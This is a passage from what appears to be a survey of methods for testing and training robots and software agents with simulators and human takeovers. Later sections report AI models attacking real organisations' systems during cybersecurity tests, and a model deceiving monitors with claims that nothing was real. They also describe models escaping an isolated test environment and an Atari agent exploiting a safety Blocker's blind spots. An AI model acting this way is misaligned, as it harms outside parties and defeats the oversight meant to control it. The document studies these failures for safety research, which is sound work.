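Jeon and colleagues made a broader comparison against RoboArena, a benchmark on which robots in different places attempt a wide range of tasks. From the starting images of its real trials, they generated 4,186 clips of 30 seconds each, or about 35 hours of behaviour, which took 100 hours on a single high-end chip. The Spearman correlation was 0.970, dropping to 0.922 when GPT-4o gave yes-or-no scores. With eight policies, the standard 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about 0.94 to almost 1. This is strong evidence that the method can rank similar policies on similar tasks.

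Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility, an operating room and five other places where large-scale robot trials are impractical. Scores in these edited scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, which the researchers take to mean that the method could support safe evaluation before deployment in such places. But nobody ran the robots in a mine or a nuclear facility. The correlation shows only that the video model ranks the policies in almost the same order whatever the background. If real mines favoured different policies, an accurate simulator would produce a lower correlation with the ordinary leaderboard.

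Tseng and colleagues had robots clear a table, putting utensils in one bin and rubbish in another. Four policies did this task, and three did a version with the destinations swapped, which the video model had not seen in training. Each policy had 36 or 37 real trials. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.984 on the familiar task and 0.870 on the swapped one.

These correlations treat each policy's score on each of the three criteria as a separate point, so seven policies yield 21 points. Some criteria are much easier than others. On average, the policies went for the right object 80% of the time but put it in the right place only 23% of the time. A simulator that predicted only the average for each criterion, and so could not tell the policies apart, would have a correlation of 0.76 with the real results. The video model's correlation of 0.929 is clearly better, but comparing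 it with 0.76 rather than zero gives a fairer measure of how well the model distinguishes the policies.

Labels also need a closer match between simulation and reality than success rates do. If a policy succeeds from the first 50 of 100 starting positions in the simulator but only from the other 50 in reality, both success rates are 50% and every label is wrong. Tseng and colleagues came closest to testing this by checking whether each simulated run ended in the same way as the real run from the same starting position, with no failure or with the same kind of failure. Their method matched the real outcome more often than three earlier video models in all four categories.

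### Whether any real trial was dangerous

All these correlations measure task success rather than harm. A robot that drops a spoon and one that hits somebody's hand can both count as failures. Even if the researchers had counted accidents, they ran too few trials to measure rare ones. A policy with no accidents in 37 trials could still have an accident rate of up to about 8%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an accident, so there is usually no real-world rate of rare accidents to compare with the simulated rate.

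Choromanski and colleagues tested safety separately. They generated scenes containing a hazard, with instructions that the robot could carry out safely or unsafely, and kept those where the outcome depended on how the robot moved. In one clip, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the robot did the same things.

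This is the best evidence so far that a video model can reveal a dangerous action before a robot carries it out, but it consists of examples and gives no rates. The researchers restaged scenes in which the video had shown unsafe behaviour, which tests for false alarms. To measure how often the video model misses a danger, they would also have to restage scenes that looked safe in the video and see whether the robot did any harm. Missed dangers matter most when people label simulated clips, because the reward model would learn that the dangerous behaviour is good.

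### Policies that reach new states

Video models make some of their worst mistakes when simulating contact between objects. Objects double when the robot grasps them, appear from nowhere or move without being pushed. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trace much of this to the shortage of failures in robot recordings, which are mostly human demonstrations. Models trained on these recordings tend to show the robot succeeding when it would have failed, which the researchers call "hallucinated success".

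The researchers' remedy was to let a robot play. A vision-language model looked at the table and proposed tasks such as pushing or stacking an object, and a general-purpose policy attempted them, often clumsily. Limits on the robot's joints and workspace allowed it to run unattended for up to eight hours. Video models trained on six hours of demonstrations or six hours of play predicted successful grasps about equally well, with errors of 0.084 and 0.082 respectively (lower is better). On missed grasps the errors were 0.080 and 0.066, a difference that a test consisting mainly of successes would hardly have revealed.

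Variety alone did not help, however. The video model trained on recordings of people steering the robot and playing freely with the objects was the worst at predicting success rates. Yin and colleagues suspect that human play differs too much from what policies do. Robot play also has a drawback, since the robot has to miss, slip and collide to record what happens. These mistakes are harmless with a bowl, some blocks and a soft toy, but could be dangerous with a kettle.

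To test the predictions, Yin and colleagues trained 18 policies of widely varying quality and ran each 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the video model. With 30 hours of robot play, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.877. Jeon and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both reported higher correlations, but Yin's policies failed in more varied ways, and 20 real trials give a standard error of about 11 percentage points on a success rate of 50%.

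Training policies inside the video model built from robot play raised their real success rates by up to 65%. In the model built from demonstrations, the policy began to exploit failures that the model did not detect, and its real success rate fell. Collecting reward labels on simulated behaviour carries the same risk, because an improving policy is likely to find simulator errors that eight fixed policies never encounter.

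Yu and colleagues reviewed about forty studies that use video models and other learned simulators to test, train or guide robots. About a dozen compared the simulator's rankings of fixed policies with real or simulated results. Essentially none reported the exploitability gap, their term for the difference between the predicted and real performance of a policy optimised against the simulator. If such a policy succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator and 40% of the time in reality, the gap is 50 percentage points, however accurately the simulator ranked policies before the optimisation.

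A simulator can detect some of its own errors. In the method of Tseng and colleagues, the network that generates the frames also infers the movements that would have produced them. If these differ too much from the movements the policy ordered, the program stops the run. Without this check, the correlation dropped from 0.929 to 0.871. A team collecting labels could use the same check to discard clips before anyone sees them. It would miss some errors, though. If the warehouse simulator extends the floor past the edge, the robot in the video rolls forward exactly as ordered, so the inferred movements match the policy's orders.

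### Software agents with imitation tools

An agent that uses software can do harm by deleting files or sending money, and people can test such agents in simulation too. In ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a language model imitated the tools by writing a plausible reply to each of the agent's commands, so no real file or account was involved. A second language model looked for harmful behaviour in the transcript. The researchers assembled 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures the system found would also be failures in the real world, so nearly a third were probably false alarms. Even the safest agent of that time failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automated judge.

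In newer tests, an agent may also conclude that it is in a simulation and act differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simulation of a real incident in which one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, had caused harm. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% implies for real settings. A person labelling such a transcript would face the same problem, because the action would be harmful in reality but the agent had reason to think it was harmless.

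The agent's reasoning can also mislead an automated judge. Anthropic ran new monitoring programs, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the record of the original incident. The programs missed the incident because they took the model's repeated statements that nothing was real as evidence that no harm was occurring.

### Simulations that were connected to the world

A robot simulated by a video model cannot break anything, because its movements only produce more video. The same is true of an agent with simulated tools. But many tests of software agents run real programs on real computers, and these tests are safe for the outside world only if the computers are isolated from it.

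In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The tests did not involve collecting labels. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. The company found the fourth in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

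Anthropic believes none of the four attacks would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the missing isolation does not fully explain what the models did. In July, the company said the models attacked mainly because they believed their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation in September, after closer study suggested that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

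Telling an agent that nothing is real is therefore a poor safeguard, and may make harmful actions more likely. The testers had also switched off the usual protections against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Collecting labels on dangerous behaviour might require switching them off too, since a safeguard that blocks the behaviour leaves nothing to label.

A test can also reach the outside world without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

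## Experiments in which a person blocks or takes over from an agent in a simulated task

When a person supervises an agent in the real world, any danger the person misses can cause damage. Researchers have therefore tested this kind of supervision largely in video games and driving simulators, where they can count accidents without anyone getting hurt.

### What an intervention tells the learner

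Suppose the warehouse robot is at position 8 and about to drive on when its supervisor brakes. The learner can infer that driving on was wrong, that braking was better, and that the situation had become risky enough for a person to step in. The supervisor also let the robot drive from 0 to 8, which suggests that those steps were acceptable. All of these inferences can be used as training labels, but any of them can be mistaken.

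| Event | Possible label | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person blocks an action | The action is unsafe in that state | The person may have blocked it for another reason |
| The person acts instead | The agent should copy this action, or prefer it to its own | The person's action may be no better |
| The person takes control at a particular moment | The risk at that moment is the most the agent should accept | People react late, or step in early to be careful |
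| The person does nothing | The agent's action is acceptable | The person may not have noticed the danger |

The supervisor usually doesn't intervene in most steps, and these steps give the weakest evidence. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If the supervisor steps in 100 times, the other 35,900 decisions appear to be approved, including any that the supervisor was too tired or distracted to judge.

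### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, relies mainly on blocked actions. It works as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action, which the person checks before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. Otherwise the agent's action goes ahead.
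3. The program stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
4. A classifier called the Blocker trains on these labels until it predicts the person's decisions well on examples held back from training.
5. The Blocker replaces the person and checks every action for as long as the agent runs.

Allowing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a safe action, so the Blocker intervenes even when the predicted probability of catastrophe is fairly low. The researchers could start with a very low probability threshold for blocking and raise it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game.

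Two of the researchers supervised each agent for the first 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
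| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. HIRL reduced the death rate in Road Runner by a factor of 50, but the agent still died 100 times per million frames. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents also learned to play well.

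Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment without any skill at the game. In Pong, moving the paddle up is enough. Losing a point would have been harder to avert, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames beforehand.

The researchers also tested whether a penalty could replace the Blocker. After the 4.5 hours of supervision, they stopped blocking the agent and only penalized it for catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in the rest of the game. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them.

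In Pong, they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. After mastering the game, the HIRL agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower this rate while it was still learning, but the attempts stopped when they also switched off learning. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need a Blocker permanently, even if it behaves well.

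The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. It prevented every catastrophe by several of these agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

An agent playing Road Runner can earn more points by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, which offers more points than the harder Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

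The Blocker probably failed because the top of the screen looks different from the positions in its training data. A reward model has the same problem when an improving policy leaves the labelled states. Training rewarded the agent for any death that the Blocker missed, so the agent learned to exploit the Blocker's mistakes that it found through random exploration. A test on held-out frames from the first 4.5 hours could not reveal this weakness, because the agent had not yet found the exploit.

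Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The two researchers who supervised the agent live knew exactly what to look for, but still made enough mistakes to affect the results. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person supervise again as the agent's behaviour changes, which would take more human time.

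### How much human time blocking takes

The Blocker needs a certain number of attempted catastrophes to learn from, and the person has to watch everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the total as

human time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker trained on 120 attempted catastrophes. Multiplying 0.8 by 166 by 120 gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

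This took little time because the agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone at first. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, after about 200,000 frames, it tried to enter in only around one observation in 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at that stage would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. So the safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to gather examples for a Blocker that could catch its remaining mistakes.

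Dangers that appear late in a task also require long periods of human supervision. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the character can die by walking off a ledge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervising those frames would take a year or more. At the pace of the Pong experiment, it would take about two and a half years without a break. An agent that learns faster would reach those rooms sooner, but it would also learn sooner to avoid the ledges, leaving fewer examples for training the Blocker.

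Given the formula, it makes sense to seek out danger, so that the person sees fewer safe observations between the useful ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this in five simulated control tasks. They sometimes started the agent near an obstacle, and they hid the environment's penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon. Supervision took about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 hours for a four-legged walking robot, at roughly 0.1 seconds per observation.

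These savings would be hard to repeat with a physical robot. The researchers labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe. This made judging quick, but some examples apparently came from actual collisions. A supervisor could instead stop the move before impact, as they point out, but would then have to predict where it leads. They also suggest using existing records of accidents.

Xu and colleagues also tried to prevent catastrophes that cannot be averted at the last moment. Before each action, their agent simulates the next several steps in a learned model, and the Blocker checks every simulated state. If the predicted probability of a catastrophe is too high in any of them, the program uses model predictive control to choose a replacement action. In one task, a puck at top speed needed 13 steps to stop. HIRL, which checks only the next action, did not reliably prevent catastrophes in this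 task, whereas the version that checks simulated steps had almost none. When the puck could stop at once, HIRL also worked well.

Looking ahead makes the method depend on a simulator again, because the Blocker cannot react to a danger that the learned model fails to predict. The check must also extend far enough ahead to leave time to stop, and the researchers had to set that distance for each task.

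### Who decides when control changes hands

In HIRL, the person has to check every action. DAgger also requires a label at every state the learner reaches, and its error bound assumes that those labels are good. Several later methods collect labels only while the expert is in control. They differ in whether the machine or the person decides when the expert takes over.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which is robot-gated. A second neural network, the safety policy, predicts whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set limit, which was 0.05 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If the predicted difference is larger, the expert drives, and the learner trains on the expert's actions in those states.

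Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with and without traffic. A learner trained only on the expert's driving completed every test lap as long as the safety policy could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. After three more rounds of training, the learner could drive the laps alone. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and could take over instantly. A person would need some warning, so they also trained a safety policy to predict large differences one second ahead, with similar results.

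The size of a difference in steering does not reliably indicate danger, since two drivers may safely pass an obstacle on opposite sides, while a small steering error beside a cliff may be fatal. EnsembleDAgger instead trains several networks to drive and lets them act only while they agree closely enough, on the assumption that disagreement indicates unfamiliar and therefore risky states. But it provides no way to choose how much disagreement to allow.

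In *HG-DAgger* (Human-Gated DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a person decide when to take over, and used the takeovers to set a safety limit. The learner drives until the person judges that it has entered a dangerous situation. The person then steers back to safety and returns control. The learner copies only what the person does during these recoveries and in the initial demonstrations.

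One reason to let the person keep control is that it improves the labels. The original DAgger can switch control between learner and expert at random from one moment to the next, so a human driver may turn the wheel and get no response. This feels like a delay in the steering and can lead the driver to overcorrect. Uninterrupted control lets the driver feel how the car responds.

The program also records the learner's "doubt" at each takeover, measured by how much its networks disagree. The limit is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the learner most resembles the finished policy.

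Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres. All policies started with 10,000 labels from an expert driver and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. The learned limit also separated safer from riskier situations. A policy that started below the limit had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre, compared with 7.5 for one that started above it. The researchers used the limit only to assess the policy and left using it to trigger a handover for later work.

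They repeated the training and testing on a physical car. The parked cars and road markings existed only in software, and a safety driver sat ready throughout. A second person, who could see the simulated obstacles, supervised the learner using an extra steering wheel and pedals. In roughly a kilometre of test driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger and plain copying each had one collision, and DAgger left the road once while plain copying left it six times.

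These numbers are too small to show which method is safest. A policy that collides once per kilometre on average would still complete a kilometre without colliding about 37% of the time. Kelly and colleagues regard the result only as a reason for further tests. They also rule out the method for tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, returned to letting the machine decide when to hand over, but without training a network to make that decision. They first record the expert and build a "reach-tube", a region around the expert's path that should contain the states the expert is likely to visit at each moment. In a simple navigation example, the expert takes over when the learner has drifted 70% of the way from the tube's centre to its edge, and returns control only once that falls to 20%. The gap between the two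 limits prevents rapid switching, an idea they took from an earlier method, LazyDAgger.

In four simulated movement tasks, TubeDAgger switched control less often than LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger without losing performance. Trained programs again served as the expert. The method must also identify which part of the tube matches the current moment, which is difficult if one run takes longer than another.

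The tube covers the states the expert usually visits, so the learner also has to hand over control in safe states missing from the expert's recordings. If a system determines when to hand over, the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but someone must still be available to take over. Saunders and colleagues add that such a system must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, because there may be no one watching when it occurs.

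### Turning takeovers into values

HG-DAgger discards what the learner did before a takeover and what it did when no takeover occurred. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of data. Its method trains a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given state, including its later consequences. Whenever the person takes over, the method assigns a target value of 1 to the human's action and −1 to the action the agent proposed.

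Actions outside a takeover have no target of their own. Instead, training sets

value of an action = γ × highest value available in the next state

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an action that leads in ten steps to a state where the best value is 1 gets a value of about 0.90. The absence of an intervention therefore isn't an automatic "good" label. An action gets a high value if it leads towards states where the person showed what to do, and a low one if it leads to states where no good action is known.

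Peng and colleagues explain the failure of a simpler scheme that gives a reward of 1 for each human action and −1 for each overridden one. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs data on what happened after an action, and an overridden action never took place. That leaves only the positive rewards. In an early experiment, the agent learned to behave badly all the time so that the person would keep taking over.

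Five students with driving licences and video game experience supervised agents in several tasks. The results below are from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. TD3 and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning programs, received the simulator's reward and had no supervisor.

| Training | Steps | Steps driven by a person | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Success in testing |
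|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving alone | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 97% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |

Proxy Value Propagation had far fewer crashes in training than TD3 or SAC, mainly because it needed far fewer steps. It crashed about as often per step as TD3. But the averages for TD3 and SAC include the later part of a long run, when they presumably drove better, so supervision may still have prevented many early crashes. Crashes happened in training even though people could take over at any moment, and people driving by themselves crashed too.

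Peng and colleagues derive a limit that helps explain this. On average, the share of steps with an unwanted action is at most

κ + ε × ψ

where κ is the rate at which the person fails to stop an unwanted action, ε is the person's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps the person controls. Suppose a supervisor lets one bad action through per 1,000 steps, makes two mistakes per 1,000 steps and drives 40% of the time. The limit is then 1.8 unwanted actions per 1,000 steps. As the agent improves and needs fewer takeovers, ψ falls, but the formula gives no guarantee better than κ. A supervisor with less to do may also pay less attention, which would raise κ.

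How well people can intervene also depends on how the agent behaves. In another driving simulator, CARLA, Peng and colleagues tried a version of their method that chose its actions partly at random. Compared with the version without randomness, the supervisor had to control almost twice as many steps, and the success rate was 20% instead of 73%. Participants said the car swerved so often that they found it hard to react when it suddenly headed off the road. Random exploration, which many learning methods rely on, can therefore worsen both the driving and the labels.

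In the same simulator, success fell to 33% when the researchers discarded the steps in which nobody had intervened. This suggests these steps are useful, but not necessarily as a sign of approval, since they also give the learner data on how one state leads to another.

### Labels on states the agent never reaches

A timely takeover keeps the agent out of the dangerous state, so the data contain no label for that state. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted states. A program calculates where the simulated car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if the agent repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. The person takes over if the path looks dangerous.

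The program then treats the takeover as a preference for the human action over the agent's, both in the current state and in the next few predicted states, which the car never visits. Cai and colleagues train the policy directly on these preferences, without a separate reward model. The training formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but replaces the reward with a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each action. The policy also learns to copy the person's actions in the states the car did visit.

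In the warehouse, the supervisor might brake at position 7 because the predicted path goes over the edge. That label is too cautious, since the robot could have gone one position further. Copying the preference for braking one step ahead gives a correct label for position 8, but copying it two steps ahead also labels position 9, where the robot is already falling and braking is useless.

Choosing how far ahead to copy the preference is therefore a compromise, which Cai and colleagues express as a bound. The learned policy's loss compared with the person grows at most in proportion to

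√(training error + label error) + state mismatch

State mismatch is the difference between the states that have labels and the states the policy visits. Copying the preference further ahead reduces this mismatch but raises the label error, because the person would no longer choose the same action. For example, a driver who swerves left around a parked car does not want to keep turning left after passing it. In MetaDrive, copying the preference four steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds of driving, worked best, and larger numbers of steps eventually reduced the success rate. At that setting, a crash predicted a full second ahead gets no label.

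Cai and colleagues compared several methods with human supervisors after 10,000 steps of training in MetaDrive.

| Method | Share of steps driven by the person | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 49% | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger (robot-gated) | 32% | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger (robot-gated) | 38% | 36% |

Training with the new method took 12 minutes. The human expert who taught the policy succeeded in 95% of runs, and the policy still failed considerably more often.

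Further tests used a trained program as the supervisor, with a fixed rule for taking over. The full method succeeded in 81% of runs. Without the preferences, the policy only copied the supervisor's actions and succeeded in 42%. When it also copied the corrections in the predicted states, as if the supervisor had demonstrated them there, it succeeded in only 36%. A correction made now is thus a poor guide to the right action a few steps later, but it can still be evidence that the agent's own action would be worse.

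In these experiments, the program usually predicted what would happen by running the driving simulator forward, which is impossible with a real car. Replacing the simulator with a simple formula for the car's motion, which assumed that all other traffic stood still, lowered the success rate only from 81% to 78%. The prediction covers just one second, so errors have little time to build up. All the tests were in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows and performs the best correction.

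### Why people take over, and how good their corrections are

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function to estimate how quickly the robot could finish from any state and after any action.

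The researchers estimated that the robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly any worse than usual, but its progress over the preceding steps had typically stalled or reversed. This suggests that people were reacting to the lack of progress rather than to individual bad actions. Many simulated supervisors in earlier research do not match this behaviour, because they step in as soon as an action is poor enough.

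An agent's recent progress only partly explains when people take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts a takeover when recent progress falls below a threshold. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct, compared with about 8% for random guesses made at the observed rate.

The corrections were often no better than what they replaced. The human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. On average, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish after a human correction as after the best action, and about twice as many after an action from an ordinary demonstration. In 30% of the intervention periods, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took over.

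These numbers measure speed, so they don't show that the corrections were unsafe. A supervisor who pulls the arm back from a fragile object would appear to have lost progress. Some corrections may also reflect a plan that differs from the robot's. If the robot has learned to grasp an object from the left and the person prefers the right, moving the arm across takes extra time even though either grasp would work.

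Even so, the results are a problem for methods that treat every human action as better than the one it replaced. By the value estimates in this study, between 30% and 48% of such labels would have been wrong. That is at least twice the rate of wrong safety labels at which DROPJ broke down. The error rate in the driving studies may have been much lower, since most licensed drivers can steer a car better than they can guide a robot arm with a hand controller.

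Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, therefore uses corrections only as hints about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the value of the steps a person controls, and keeps that bonus from raising the value of the steps before the takeover. Otherwise the agent could learn to get into trouble, much as the agent did in the early experiment by Peng and colleagues. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer, and the policy then depends mainly on the task's own reward. This solves the problem of poor corrections only if the task has such a reward, so it doesn't help when people's labels are the only source of the goal.

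Using the moment of takeover as a safety label is even riskier. Suppose the warehouse robot gets stuck at position 3 and the supervisor impatiently drives it on. A learner that treats every takeover as a sign of danger would mark position 3 as unsafe. RLIF, for example, gives a negative reward to the behaviour that leads to a takeover, whatever the reason for it. A supervisor who watches mainly for stalled progress may also let a robot drive quickly towards the edge, because it makes good progress until the last moment. The learner would then treat the lack of a takeover as approval.

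The study does not show that people would ignore such a danger. None of its three tasks involved a hazard, and the researchers had asked participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain the link with stalled progress. Supervisors in HIRL were instructed to block one specific outcome, while participants in the driving studies could also take over because of a traffic violation or because they would have driven differently. Only the HIRL labels were purely about catastrophes. In the other studies, the learner received the same label for a near-collision as for a matter of preference. A separate button for danger could have distinguished the two.

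## Trials on physical robots with a person ready to take over

When Kelly and colleagues tried HG-DAgger on a physical car, the parked cars it had to avoid existed only in software. In the trials below, the objects are real, and a mistake can break them or the robot. Most use a robot arm on a bench, with an operator sitting nearby who has a foot pedal, a joystick or a 3D mouse (a knob the operator pushes in the direction the arm should move).

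Training usually begins with a small set of demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task repeatedly while a program updates its policy. When an attempt goes wrong, the operator takes control, corrects the robot and hands control back. The program stores and trains on both the robot's actions and the operator's. In many of these systems, the robot also receives a reward each time it completes the task, so it learns about the goal from both rewards and takeovers.

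### RLIF: a penalty for needing help

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation altogether. RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) therefore learns from when the person steps in, and the correction itself need not be good.

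1. The robot follows its current policy while a person watches.
2. When the person steps in, the program gives the step just before the takeover a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. The person may steer for a few steps before letting go, and can step in several times during one attempt.
4. The program adds all the steps to its data, trains the policy by reinforcement learning to incur as few penalties as possible, and returns to step 1.

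The discount factor spreads the penalty to earlier actions, so the robot learns to avoid the actions that led to the takeover as well as the last one before it. The penalty can also fall on a safe step. If the warehouse supervisor takes over at position 8 because the robot is about to keep driving, the step from 7 to 8 is penalized even though it was safe.

These rewards contain no description of the task, so everything depends on when the person intervenes. Luo and colleagues assume that the person has some way of judging how good an action is, and usually steps in when

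value of the person's action > value of the robot's action + δ

where δ is the shortfall the person tolerates. In their simulations, the probability of a takeover was typically 95% when this condition held and 5% when it did not. The condition covers slowness as well as danger, and it has to. If the person stepped in only to prevent accidents, a robot that stood still would never incur a penalty, and RLIF would count it as perfect. An operator who also takes over when the robot dawdles, as those in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues did, can teach it the task, but the penalty then no longer marks danger in particular.

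Under this assumption, Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(shortfall of the person's judgement, shortfall of the person's actions) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

The shortfall of the person's judgement is how much less reward than the best policy a policy would earn if it always did what the person considers best, even if the person lacks the skill to do it. The error rate ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the person's actions or from that ideal, whichever is more often. Of the two shortfalls, the corresponding bound for DAgger contains only that of the person's actions. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the person controlling the robot would earn 40, and a policy that always followed the person's judgement would earn 90. With δ = 0.5, ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5. RLIF then falls short of the best policy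 by at most 15, and DAgger by at most 65.

In simulations that used programs as experts, RLIF's advantage was largest when the expert was poor. On a hopping robot task, with an expert that scored about 15, RLIF produced a policy that scored 108, compared with 25 for HG-DAgger. The timing of interventions usually mattered a great deal. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the average score fell from 78 to 35 when the interventions were made at random times. On the hopping task, though, random interventions still led to an average score of 91, so good timing cannot explain all of RLIF's success there.

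Luo and colleagues trained a physical arm, with a human operator ready to take over, to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. The arm also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. The training was fast for 2023 and required no reward for completing the task. Luo and colleagues did not report how often the arm hit something or dropped the cloth, and they left the safety of such exploration to future work.

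### Giving corrections more weight

Other systems do use the person's corrections and must decide how much weight to give them. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, which learns to copy recorded actions and weights them by sorting the recorded steps into four groups. Human interventions always make up half of the training weight. Steps just before an intervention get no weight, because the person evidently thought the robot was going wrong. Demonstrations keep the share they have in the data, and the robot's other steps make up the rest.

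Suppose demonstrations make up 20% of the recorded steps, interventions 5%, the steps before interventions 5%, and the robot's other steps 70%. Each intervention step then counts ten times as much as it would without weighting, and each of the robot's other steps counts less than half as much. Sirius only avoids copying the steps before a takeover, whereas RLIF teaches the robot that those steps were bad.

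HIL-SERL, a 2024 system that several later teams compare their own work against, combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. As Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++*, it stores every correction twice, once with the robot's general experience and once with the demonstrations, and draws training examples from both sets. It therefore trains on corrections more often than on the robot's own steps. Because the robot also receives a reward for completing the task, it can eventually do better than the person who corrected it.

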